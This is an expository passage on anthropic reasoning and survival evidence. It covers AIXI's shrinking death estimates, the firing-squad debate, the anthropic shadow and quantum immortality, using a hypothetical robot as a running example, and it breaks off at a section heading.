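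*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in early observations of that condition, nearly 20% of children died before the age of three. The absence of pain doesn't explain all of these deaths, because the children also can't sweat properly and may die of overheating. Survival has since improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and closer supervision, which supports Hutter's view that upbringing can provide protection.

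Individual cases also support it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers without distress while teething, but had stopped by the age of five because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The woman in *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* had reached 37 with burns, eye and tongue injuries, and fairly minor fractures. The 42-year-old man in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* had fared worse. He often burnt his fingers on cigarettes, and repeated injuries he couldn't feel had destroyed several of his joints. His older brother, who had similar symptoms, had died in an accident.

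Case reports can't show how much teaching reduces the danger, since doctors tend to write up unusual patients. But they suggest that teaching can only partly replace pain, even for people, who can understand that they are mortal and see what happens to others. Most children learn about heights from small falls that hurt, without having to fall from a roof. Similarly, the robot could learn about anvils from a spanner dropped on its casing, provided it expected a heavier object to do more of the same kind of damage.

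## What may an agent infer from having survived so far?

The robot can also learn about a danger by exposing itself to it and surviving. Suppose it carries parts across a yard, along a route that it thinks is equally likely to be harmless or to destroy one robot in ten on each trip. It makes 20 trips and comes back every time. On a harmless route that was certain to happen. On a risky route the probability was 0.9 to the power 20, or about 0.12. Since the two hypotheses started level, Bayes' rule gives

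P(risky | 20 safe trips) = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 1) ≈ 11%

The robot's estimate of the danger on its next trip falls too, from 5% at the start to about 1.1%.

Every safe trip lowers the probability the robot assigns to the risky hypothesis. Only its own destruction could raise that probability, but a destroyed robot can't update. If the route destroys one robot in ten, a robot that survives 20 trips will think the danger is about nine times smaller than it is.

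### The death-free twin

Martin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to AIXI in any dangerous environment. They compare the true environment, μ, with its normalised version, μ_norm, which has no missing probability and is therefore a twin of μ in which nobody dies. If L is the chance of death after history h and action a, then for every percept e,

μ(e | h, a) = (1 − L) × μ_norm(e | h, a)

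In the workshop, where L was 0.1, μ gives either picture nine tenths of the probability that the twin does. Once a picture arrives, Bayes' rule therefore gives

new odds of μ against the twin = old odds × (1 − L)

It follows directly that the odds of the true environment against its twin never rise, and that they fall whenever the agent survives a step that might have killed it (Theorem 10). The more danger AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is in the safe twin. The result requires only that the agent's hypotheses include both environments, so it also applies to other Bayesian agents of this type, whatever their priors.

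By Theorem 11, if μ is computable, AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of dying, which is the loss of its whole mixture, tends to zero over time with probability 1 for any sequence of actions.

1. At each step, take the probability that the twin gives to the next percept, subtract the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to it, and square the difference.
2. Average these squares over all histories, weighting each history by its probability in μ, and add up the averages for all steps.
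3. The twin gives every history at least as much probability as μ does, so using the twin's weights instead can only make the total larger.
4. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits this larger total to about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin.
5. An endless sum of squares can stay below a fixed limit only if the squares shrink to zero. The mixture's forecasts therefore approach the twin's, which leave no probability missing.

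The proof of Theorem 11 depends on Solomonoff's prior, so the theorem does not extend to every Bayesian agent. Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero in a safe environment. In theory, then, AIXI ends up with the same belief in a deadly environment as in a safe one.

### Surviving to the limit

A guarantee "with probability 1" is weaker than usual here, because the total probability μ assigns to histories shrinks as they get longer. At a constant risk of 10% per step, the robot has a 12% chance of surviving 20 steps, about one chance in 38,000 of surviving 100, and no chance of surviving forever. Endless histories therefore have total probability zero, so any claim about them, including that AIXI's estimate tends to 100%, holds with only probability-zero exceptions.

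The sum in the proof has the same weakness. At a constant 10% risk, the weights from μ add up to 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the next, 0.81 after that, and 10 over all steps. No squared difference can exceed 1, so the total can't exceed 10 for any predictor, even one that gives every picture a probability of zero.

The theorem is more informative when the danger fades. Suppose the first trip carries a 10% risk and each later trip carries half the risk of the one before. The robot now has about an 81% chance of surviving forever, and AIXI's estimate still tends to zero, but so does the real risk. In general, an agent has a chance of surviving forever only if the risks it faces add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink towards zero. So, apart from histories of probability zero, an agent that survives forever is right to let its estimate of the risk tend to zero. Martin and colleagues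 write that AIXI's estimate vanishes whatever the true chance of death, which is correct but sounds more alarming than it should.

The real error comes earlier, in an agent that has survived a constant risk for a long time and still faces it. Theorem 10 applies to this agent at every step. But each safe step multiplies the odds against the twin by exactly the chance of surviving that step, so an agent rarely survives long enough to be badly misled. The odds shift by a factor of 1,000 towards the twin only when the chance of having survived that long has fallen to one in 1,000. On the robot's risky route this takes 66 trips, and about one in a thousand robots that set out would survive to hold the mistaken belief.

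### The cliff

Martin and colleagues also describe an environment in which AIXI continues to believe that it can die. One action is always safe, and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain to kill. AIXI never jumps, so it receives the same safe percept at every step. Its actions carry no risk in μ, so each step multiplies the odds by 1, and a twin in which the jump is survivable never becomes more probable relative to μ. AIXI comes to expect that it will live forever, given how it behaves, but it doesn't conclude that it is immortal. It could become sure of that only by taking risks and surviving.

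Suppose the robot's yard has a quarry with a sound footbridge over it, and the robot assigns a 50% probability to the quarry's edge crumbling under anything heavy. After a thousand trips over the bridge, it still assigns 50%, because the trips don't test the edge. This is useful for a cautious agent, since avoiding a danger does not weaken the belief that leads the agent to avoid it.

However, the belief lasts only if the hypothesis behind it implies no risk in what the agent does every day. The robot may fear the edge because it suspects that the ground under the whole yard is rotten, in which case the footbridge would also collapse on one crossing in ten. If the robot initially gives this a 50% probability, 20 safe crossings lower that to 11%, and its fear of the edge decreases too.

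### Are the survivors mistaken?

Martin and colleagues attribute their result to an observation selection effect. AIXI experiences only histories in which it is alive, and infers that its environment is probably safe. Counting agents shows that this inference is not a mistake, although the description makes it sound like one.

Suppose an engineer sends out 2,000 robots, half on harmless routes and half on risky ones, without telling them which. After 20 trips, all 1,000 robots on the harmless routes are still running, along with about 122 of those on the risky routes. Those 122 are 11% of the 1,122 survivors, and every survivor assigns an 11% probability to being on a risky route. If they all make one more trip, about 12 of them (1.1%) won't come back, which is the risk they expected. Their beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things they consider 11% likely are true 11% of the time.

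Each of the 122 underestimates its own danger, and each of the other 1,000 overestimates it. The update looks bad only if we examine the 122 alone, just as forecasts of a 10% chance of rain look too low if we check only the days when it rained.

The survivors are calibrated because their prior matched the engineer's choice of routes. Suppose instead that the engineer puts 1,800 robots on risky routes and 200 on harmless ones, while the robots still start with a probability of 50% for each kind of route.

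| Safe trips so far | Survivors' probability of being on a risky route | Survivors actually on one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 76% |
| 20 | 11% | 52% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The survivors' odds are wrong by a factor of nine in every row, just as they were before the first trip. The percentages converge, but largely because most of the robots on the risky routes have been destroyed. So the error comes from the prior, and the robots can't discover it by surviving.

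A prior can also give too little weight to dangers that start late. Twenty safe crossings of a footbridge are evidence against a constant risk of collapse, but not against the possibility that the bridge holds for 20 crossings and snaps on the next. A robot that never considered wear would therefore get no warning from its record.

Survival also does not reduce a risk that the agent already knows. If the engineer had told the robot that its route destroyed one traveller in ten, the robot should expect a 10% risk on trip 21, just as on trip 1. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives an example from ancestry. Every person has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the earliest life, although 99.9% of all species have died out and the line has survived at least five mass extinctions. It would be wrong to conclude from this that we will be equally lucky in future.

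### The firing squad

The headcount seems to justify the robot lowering its estimate from 50% to 11%, but one philosophical school of thought implies that it should not change its estimate at all. The dispute grew out of the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the finding that life is possible only if certain physical constants fall within narrow ranges. Some philosophers take this as evidence that somebody designed the universe. Critics answer that nobody could have observed constants that rule out life, so observing constants that allow it is no evidence of anything.

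The philosopher John Leslie replied in 1989 with a story about a firing squad. Sharpshooters fire at a prisoner from close range, and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed her own death, but it seems absurd for her to conclude that her survival needs no explanation. Suppose she had thought there was a 1% chance that the execution was fake, and that a real squad would miss completely one time in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, she should now be 99.9% sure it was fake.

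Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, denied that she could argue this way. Schnall (2009), in *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument*, sets out his reasoning, which begins with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A fisherman catches only fish that are at least ten inches long, and infers that the lake contains no smaller ones. But smaller fish slip through his net, so he would have had the same sort of catch whatever was in the lake. Once he takes the net into account, the catch has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis and favours neither. Sober treated the prisoner's presence as an observer in the same way as the net:

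P(alive | fake, and there to observe) = P(alive | real, and there to observe) = 1

On this view, her survival favours neither hypothesis. The robot's 20 safe trips would not be evidence for either hypothesis, so its probability for the risky route would stay at 50%.

Sober offered two explanations of why the prisoner's inference seems so reasonable. One is that we confuse her with a bystander, who could have seen her die and may therefore treat her survival as evidence. Schnall finds this bizarre, because she and the bystander would be giving the same argument from the same facts. Sober's other explanation is that she may say her survival makes a fake more probable than before, so long as she doesn't say that a fake made her survival more likely. Schnall shows that Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because

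P(fake | alive) ÷ P(fake) = P(alive | fake) ÷ P(alive)

If both probabilities on the right are 1, her 1% stays at 1%.

Sober later changed his mind about the prisoner but still held that fine-tuning was a different case. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025), Fumagalli cites him as accepting by 2019 that selection effects don't undermine the finding that life needs a narrow range of values.

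### Why survival is unlike a net

Other philosophers had rejected Sober's conclusion from the start, but they disagreed about where his argument went wrong. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2005 that Sober wrongly assumes the prisoner knows she will observe her survival. If she knew that, she would have no reason to fear the guns. She knows only that *if* she observes the outcome, she will find herself alive. This is true whether the execution is fake or real, and it doesn't guarantee her survival in either case, so a real squad is still far more likely to kill her.

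Schnall replies that Weisberg gives no reason for counting only what the prisoner knew before the shots. Afterwards she knows that she is alive, and a general rule of reasoning is to use all the evidence one has.

Schnall's answer relies on the difference between implying something and explaining it. Given the position of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow implies the pole's height but doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, the prisoner's survival implies that the bullets missed, but her survival doesn't explain why they missed. The holes in the fisherman's net, by contrast, do explain why his fish are large. Schnall therefore recommends imagining the moment before the event and asking how probable each hypothesis made it. For the robot, that moment is before the first trip, when the probability of 20 safe returns was 1 on a harmless route and 0.12 on a risky one.

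Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, reaches the same figures without appealing to causes. He treats the fact that one is around to observe as one more piece of evidence. Let E be what somebody observes, and I the information about how they came to observe it. Sober compared hypotheses by P(E | H, I), which takes I for granted. Kotzen compares them by

P(E and I | H) = P(E | H, I) × P(I | H)

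If the robot is still there to look at its record, the record is certain to be safe, so the first factor is 1 for both routes. The second factor, P(I | H), is the chance that the robot is still there. It is 1 for the harmless route and 0.12 for the risky one, so the answer is again 11%. In Eddington's example, the size of the holes in the net doesn't depend on the fish in the lake, so P(I | H) is the same for both hypotheses and the catch is still no evidence.

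Kotzen changes the fishing story to test the two rules. An assistant knows what is in the lake and chooses the net to match. If most of the fish are large, the assistant hands over a net with large holes, and if most are small, one with small holes. Someone receives the net with large holes and catches a large fish. That net could not have caught anything else, so under Sober's rule the catch is no evidence about the lake. But the choice of net was a strong clue. If the assistant picks the matching net nine times out of ten, the odds are nine to one that most of the fish are large.

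Anyone who uses Sober's rule must also decide how much to take for granted. The net's holes are a fact about how the fisherman made his observation, but so is the fact that he pulled up a large fish. If he takes that for granted as well, his catch has a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, and no observation is ever evidence for anything. Kotzen's rule avoids this problem by counting every fact as evidence, whether one includes it in E or in I.

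Kotzen's account is the most convincing of the three because it applies Bayes' rule to everything the robot knows, agrees with the headcount, and leads a robot and an onlooker who share a prior to the same answer.

Robots that didn't treat their own survival as evidence would also be destroyed more often. Suppose one of two routes is harmless, the other destroys nine travellers in ten, and a robot can't tell which is which. It picks one at random, comes back, and has to go out again. By Bayes' rule, it should now be 91% sure that it took the harmless route. Robots that stick to their first route have a 50.5% chance of surviving both trips. Robots that switch are certain to take the deadly route once, so only 10% survive. If surviving the first trip were no evidence, the robot would have no reason to prefer sticking to switching.

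### Evidence that nobody receives

Sober's original argument does rest on a real asymmetry, because an agent can never receive the evidence "I am dead." Suppose the engineer waits at the gate while the robot makes its first trip, and both give the route a 50% chance of being risky. There is a 95% chance that the robot comes back, which would lower the engineer's probability to 47.4%, and a 5% chance that it doesn't, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is 50%, so the engineer can't tell beforehand which way the evidence will point. The robot can tell beforehand, because any opinion it has after the trip will be 47.4%.

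This makes the robot's trips look like a rigged test. In *Tell me you love me*, Titelbaum (2010) calls an investigation "no-lose" if it can justify a claim but can't undermine it. He links this to an old idea in epistemology, that an investigation that can't count against a conclusion can't count in its favour either. Schnall mentions somebody who denies that she snores because she stayed awake all night and heard nothing. Her test really is worthless, since she would have heard nothing whether or not she snores.

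The robot's trips are different because they could have gone badly. On a risky route, there was an 88% chance that the robot would fail to complete all 20, although it would not have survived to record the failure. A favourable result is not evidence if it was equally likely whatever the truth, but the robot's result was about eight times as likely on a harmless route as on a risky one. The old idea is sound if it means that the result could have been unfavourable, but not if it means that the investigator must have been able to learn of an unfavourable result.

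A robot can therefore learn from its survival only if its hypotheses include its own destruction, an outcome it will never observe. Normalising each hypothesis before comparing them removes that outcome, which amounts to taking the robot's survival for granted, as Sober did. Each hypothesis then predicts a safe return with certainty, so the robot's credence stays at 50% whether it has survived 20 trips or 20,000.

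The robot also had a prior before it set out, whereas nobody has one before coming into existence. Kotzen thinks the same reasoning applies anyway. If doctors either stored the fertilised egg that became you with great care or threw it around the laboratory, your existence is evidence that they were careful. This is plausible, but you would have to work out what to believe without assuming that you exist. Fumagalli acknowledges a similar difficulty for versions of the fine-tuning argument that start from the bare fact that the universe permits life. The problem is harder when the hypotheses disagree about how many observers there are, because the answer then depends on contested rules for self-locating belief.

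## Does the record of past disasters understate the danger when only survivors can read it?

People estimate many natural dangers from the Earth's past. Geologists count craters to learn how often large asteroids hit, and layers of ash to learn how often the biggest volcanoes erupt. But no geologist could find traces of a recent impact that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to look. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such counts therefore tend to underestimate the danger. The title refers to the disasters that no survivor could discover.

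One of their examples is an asteroid 100 kilometres across. Nobody could discover that one had hit the Earth in the last million years, so they think the lack of such a discovery doesn't show that these impacts are extremely rare. Erosion is a separate problem because it removes old craters whether or not the impacts killed anyone.

### The toy model

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single disaster, an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. (According to one disputed hypothesis, Toba reduced humanity to about 1,000 people.) Let P be the probability that such an eruption happens in a given period, and Q the probability that humans survive it. Given that we exist, Bayes' rule makes the probability that one happened in our past

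P(eruption | we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Out of 100 Earths, 50 have no eruption, and all still have people. The other 50 have an eruption, and only 5 of these still have people. So 5 of the 55 inhabited Earths, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the chance of one was 50%. The formula gives η = 0.55 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. They infer that history can't give us any confidence in estimates for events that nobody would survive.

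They expect the bias only for dangers that could have destroyed us or our ancestors, are uncertain enough, and are measured mainly from records on Earth. Evidence from elsewhere reduces it. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, because none of those explosions would have prevented the count. In an earlier version of the argument, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) mentions the nearby star Tau Ceti, which may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun. Any Earth-like planet there has probably had a much rougher history than ours.

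### Why the bias cancels

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance of eruptions with the frequency that survivors should expect to find. A geologist instead knows the frequency and has to estimate the chance.

Suppose geologists divide the human past into 11 periods and find one eruption, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. They compare two hypotheses. Under "Frequent", the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, and under "Rare" it is 1/11. If Frequent is true, survivors should expect to find about one eruption in 11 periods, which matches what the geologists found, but it would be very unlikely for anyone to survive all 11 periods.

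| | Frequent | Rare | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for Rare |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for Frequent |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for Rare |

The argument for the shadow relies on the second row and omits the first. If eruptions were harmless, one eruption in 11 periods would also favour Rare by 72 to 1. We had a 10% chance of surviving the only eruption under either hypothesis, so its deadliness doesn't affect the comparison. Thomas concludes that the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

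*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) had reached the same result by imagining catastrophes that kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky know that records like theirs show too few catastrophes on average. But a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A formula in *Anthropic Shadow* itself has the same consequence. Let α be the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, and β the chance that a disaster is lethal. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

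(number of ways to choose k periods from N) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Since β appears only in the last factor, which doesn't contain α, the estimate of α is the same whether the disasters are mild or deadly. If every value of α was equally likely to begin with, finding two disasters in four periods gives an average estimate of 1/2 in both cases, just as two heads in four tosses would for a coin.

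### Jack and Jill

A defender of the shadow might reply that a blue sky is different from being alive, because people under a green sky could still see it. Thomas answers by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, where an eruption could have prevented his existence, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so the long survival of people there is clearly evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare.

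Jack has the same evidence as Jill, except that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". This could justify a different estimate only if "I am Jack" were more probable at some eruption rates than at others. But both know that Jack and Jill exist, so at every rate each could be either of the same two people. Thomas thinks each should treat being Jack and being Jill as equally likely, in which case Jack should make the same estimate as Jill.

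Thomas also explains why the shadow seems so much like ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose David looks for ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence about the diet. Whether the shadow is real depends on whether we are more like the people chosen because they survived or the people chosen at random, which is a question about self-locating belief.

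### Rules for sampling observers

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (Taylor, 2023) states them as procedures for predicting what you will observe.

- **The self-sampling assumption.** Pick a possible world according to its prior probability, then pick an observer at random from those in it.
- **The self-indication assumption.** Pick a possible world according to its prior probability multiplied by the number of observers in it, then pick an observer at random.

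The first rule also requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you count yourself as a random draw. It might contain every human who ever lives, or only those alive now, and the choice can change the answer.

The two rules disagree about the doomsday argument. Suppose it is equally likely that there will be a billion humans in total or a trillion, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Under self-sampling, with all humans in the reference class, your place in the order is 1,000 times more likely if there will only be a billion, so you should expect humanity to end early. Under self-indication, the larger total starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour because it includes more people. Learning your place in the order cancels this, so each total is again 50% likely.

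Taylor nevertheless shows that neither rule supports the shadow in a simple model of the Cold War. There is one inhabited world, and the risk that a cold war ends in extinction is either 99% or 10%, with equal probability. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it unless there is extinction. Under either rule, people who find themselves alive after a cold war should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. Self-indication gives the higher risk a lower starting probability (43.6% rather than 50%), because dangerous worlds have fewer people on average. But every world that remains possible after the war has two billion people, so the two rules then give the same odds.

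Taylor adds Michael Vassar's argument that a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If the risk of nuclear war were high, most people might therefore live after at least one such war and find evidence of it, but we find no such evidence.

### A million planets

The best defence of the anthropic shadow requires many inhabited planets. Suppose there are a million, all with the same number of people. On hypothesis A, none of them faces any risk. On hypothesis B, each has a 90% risk of losing all its people. The two hypotheses start out equally probable, and after the danger has passed, you find yourself alive.

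Under hypothesis A, a million planets still have people, and under B about 100,000 do. If your reference class contains only the people alive after the danger, everyone in it is on a surviving planet under either hypothesis. The probability of finding yourself on one is therefore 1 under both, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Your survival gives you no evidence about which hypothesis is true, as the argument for the shadow requires.

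Self-indication weights each hypothesis by its number of living observers. This gives odds of 1,000,000 to 100,000, or 10 to 1 for A, so the probability of B is 1/11, about 9%. Ordinary updating with a single planet gives the same answer, since the planet was certain to survive under A and had a 10% chance of surviving under B.

A wider reference class gives a result in between. Suppose the class also includes people who lived before the danger, and that a surviving planet has as many people afterwards as before. Then on A, half of all observers live after the danger, compared with 1/11 on B, so the odds are 5.5 to 1 for A.

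| Method | Odds of A against B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among people alive after the danger | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Self-sampling among people before and after | 5.5 to 1 | 15% |
| Self-indication | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Ordinary updating with one planet | 10 to 1 | 9% |

This is the best defense of the shadow that Crisford could find, and it requires both the many planets and the narrow class. With only one planet, the class would probably be empty if B were true, so the fact that it has a member would be evidence for A. With a million planets, the class is practically certain to have members even if B were true. The same reasoning explains why we live on a planet with a comfortable temperature, since there are a great many planets and observers are bound to be on the suitable ones.

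Crisford objects that the narrow class is arbitrary. It should contain only observers at the same point in history as us, including any aliens, but "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after language does. Bostrom, one of the three who proposed the shadow, had earlier rejected the doomsday argument because it depends too much on the reference class, but the shadow depends on it just as much.

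Participants in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, which Rose (2024) opened with a post of the same title, examined the defence more closely. Lukas Finnveden showed that self-sampling can weaken the evidence from survival when there are several planets, though only slightly unless the reference class is narrow. Finnveden thought a class restricted to one period of history might produce a real anthropic shadow, but called it a wild choice. Trammell replied that nobody seemed to have argued for such a class.

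Finnveden also pointed out that the effect disappears if the planets differ. Suppose half of the million planets are safe and the other half face the 90% risk. Afterwards, 500,000 safe planets and about 50,000 dangerous ones still have people. Your chance of being on a dangerous one is 1/11, or about 9%, even with the narrow class. So the defence works best for a danger that is the same everywhere, such as one that follows from the laws of physics, and is much weaker for volcanoes and asteroids, which are likely to threaten some planets more than others.

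Thomas's argument also relies on a contested assumption, that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances. If an eruption has a 10% chance, they should initially give it a probability of 10%. Someone who matched their beliefs to the chances before learning who they were could end up with different probabilities afterward, as in the doomsday argument. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point. This is sensible, because otherwise we could hardly estimate a coin's bias without working out how each toss might affect the future population.

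### The date of the Earth's formation

Before this criticism appeared, other researchers had looked for estimates that the shadow couldn't distort. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) asked how often natural events permanently sterilise or destroy planets, partly in response to fears that particle colliders might set off such an event. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued in 1983 that colliders are safe because cosmic rays cause far more energetic collisions, and the Earth and Moon have survived these for about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom thought such arguments gave a false sense of security, since observers will find their own planet intact however common these disasters are.

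They first looked at objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. For example, we know that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, because we would still notice its gravity. The remaining risk is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. We could never see it destroy another planet, because the light from that event would reach us at the same moment as the decay itself.

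For vacuum decay they used the Earth's age. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If destruction were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ the average time before a region is destroyed. Then the share of observers whose planets formed at time t is proportional to

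f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to survive to a given date than to a date four billion years earlier. The time observers take to evolve doesn't affect the calculation, provided it doesn't depend on when their planet formed. Tegmark and Bostrom found that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They added that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times more often than colliders do, which puts the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

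The method assumes a constant rate of destruction and relies on a model of planet formation, whose errors could change the results by about 20%. It covers only permanent destruction unrelated to human activity. It also treats the Earth as a typical draw from all planets with observers, which is a form of self-sampling.

Thomas argues that the precaution was unnecessary. Our region has lasted for the whole age of the universe, about 13.7 billion years. Setting e^(−13.7/τ) equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 4.5 billion years at the same 95% level. If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is sound but weaker than necessary.

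### The age of the human species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk to humans from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

They then asked which extinction rates would make it implausible that we had survived this long. Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo* for about 2 million. The table gives the annual extinction risk that would make surviving that long only a tenth, or a millionth, as likely as it would be if the risk were negligible.

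| Record of survival | A tenth as likely | A millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They therefore consider an annual risk above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible, and one above 1 in 87,000 unlikely.

To check for selection bias, they supposed that a species must pass some further stage, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. They modelled this stage in four ways. In the simplest, it can happen by chance at any time, and allowing for the bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however rare the stage is. For example, if a species typically dies out after 1,000 years and science takes a million years on average to develop, the few species that develop it will do so unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, and will look back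 on a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

The bias is severe only if science almost never develops early. In the extreme model, science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 of humanity's 200,000 years of survival count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is about two in a billion. It would be odd to accept that much luck in surviving while ruling out any luck in developing science early. Modern behaviour such as making art also appeared at very different times, as early as 164,000 years ago in parts of Africa but only about 45,000 years ago in Europe.

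Thomas thinks that even the extreme model gives no reason to change the limits. The correction assumes that humans lasted long enough to study their past, but their survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Once we include that evidence, we get the original formula back, multiplied by a number that is the same for every rate.

Other evidence makes this dispute less important. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals, the frequency of mass extinctions and the lifespans of related human species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years. But the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so our long survival can't show that nuclear weapons are safe.

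### From a species to one robot

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues remark that a machine would also have to allow for selection bias if its ability to estimate a danger depended on how great the danger was. The robot under the anvil is such a machine, since it can't estimate anything once its computer is crushed. Whether the bias changes the robot's answer depends on how the robot came to be asked.

Suppose a factory makes robots in batches of a million, and each robot sits beneath an anvil held up by a bolt. In half of the batches every bolt is sound. In the other half each bolt has a 90% chance of failing and dropping its anvil on the robot. An engineer then visits every batch and questions one survivor, chosen at random. Half of the robots questioned come from bad batches, because even a bad batch has about 100,000 survivors. A robot that knows the engineer chose it this way should put the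 chance that its batch is bad at 50%.

But if all the survivors ask themselves the same question, only 1 in 11 of them comes from a bad batch, and each should answer 9%. The narrow reference class gives the answer for a robot that somebody picked because it had survived, like David's hundred-year-olds. A robot considering its own anvil is more like the people he might have picked when they were young, because it existed before the danger and could easily have been destroyed. The comparison is less certain for a species that came into existence only after its ancestors had survived, which is why the shadow has had more defenders in that case.

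The robot can therefore take its own record at face value. If it has run for 1,000 days, its survival would be less than a tenth as likely under a constant daily risk of destruction above about 1 in 430 as under no risk. If anvils have fallen on it twice in that time, it can estimate that they fall about once every 500 days, however deadly they are.

It is harder to learn how deadly anvils are. In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, only the factor (1 − β)^k contains the lethality, β, and it equals 1 when no disaster has happened. If the robot considers every value of β equally likely, its average estimate stays at 1/2 until an anvil falls. Surviving one fall would reduce it to 1/3, and surviving two to 1/4. So a robot with a long, quiet record has good evidence that anvils seldom fall, but no evidence that it would survive one.

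## Should an agent expect to go on because it cannot experience being dead?

Some physicists and philosophers would offer the robot an argument for expecting to survive the anvil, whatever its record. They would say that the robot will experience nothing if the anvil flattens its computer, so the only thing it could see next is the anvil missing, and it should expect to see that. This is plainly a bad argument if there is only one world, because the robot may not see anything next. The argument is harder to answer if the anvil hits in one world and misses in another.

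### The quantum gun

Some particles have a property called spin, and quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a combination of "spin up" and "spin down". Anyone who measures the spin finds one or the other. On the traditional account, measurement makes the combination collapse into a single result. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that nothing collapses. On his view, now called the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen, in branches of reality that hardly affect each other afterwards. Each branch contains an observer who saw one result. Quantum mechanics also gives each branch a number between 0 and 1, which the philosopher David Lewis called its intensity. In repeated experiments, a result with an intensity of 0.5 occurs about half the time.

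*The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Tegmark 1997) describes a thought experiment with a gun that measures a particle's spin each time someone pulls the trigger. It fires if the spin is down and only clicks if the spin is up. The experimenter first aims it at a sandbag and hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Then she puts her head in front of it, and her assistant pulls the trigger ten more times. If measurements cause collapse, she should expect to hear perhaps a click or two and then nothing. But if every result happens, Tegmark argues, she is certain to hear ten clicks, because after each trigger pull the only version of her with any perceptions is one that heard a click. Ten clicks in a row have a probability of 1/1,024 if measurements cause collapse, so she could reject collapse with 99.9% confidence. She could never convince anyone else, because in almost every branch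 the assistant sees her die.

### Lewis's corrected rule

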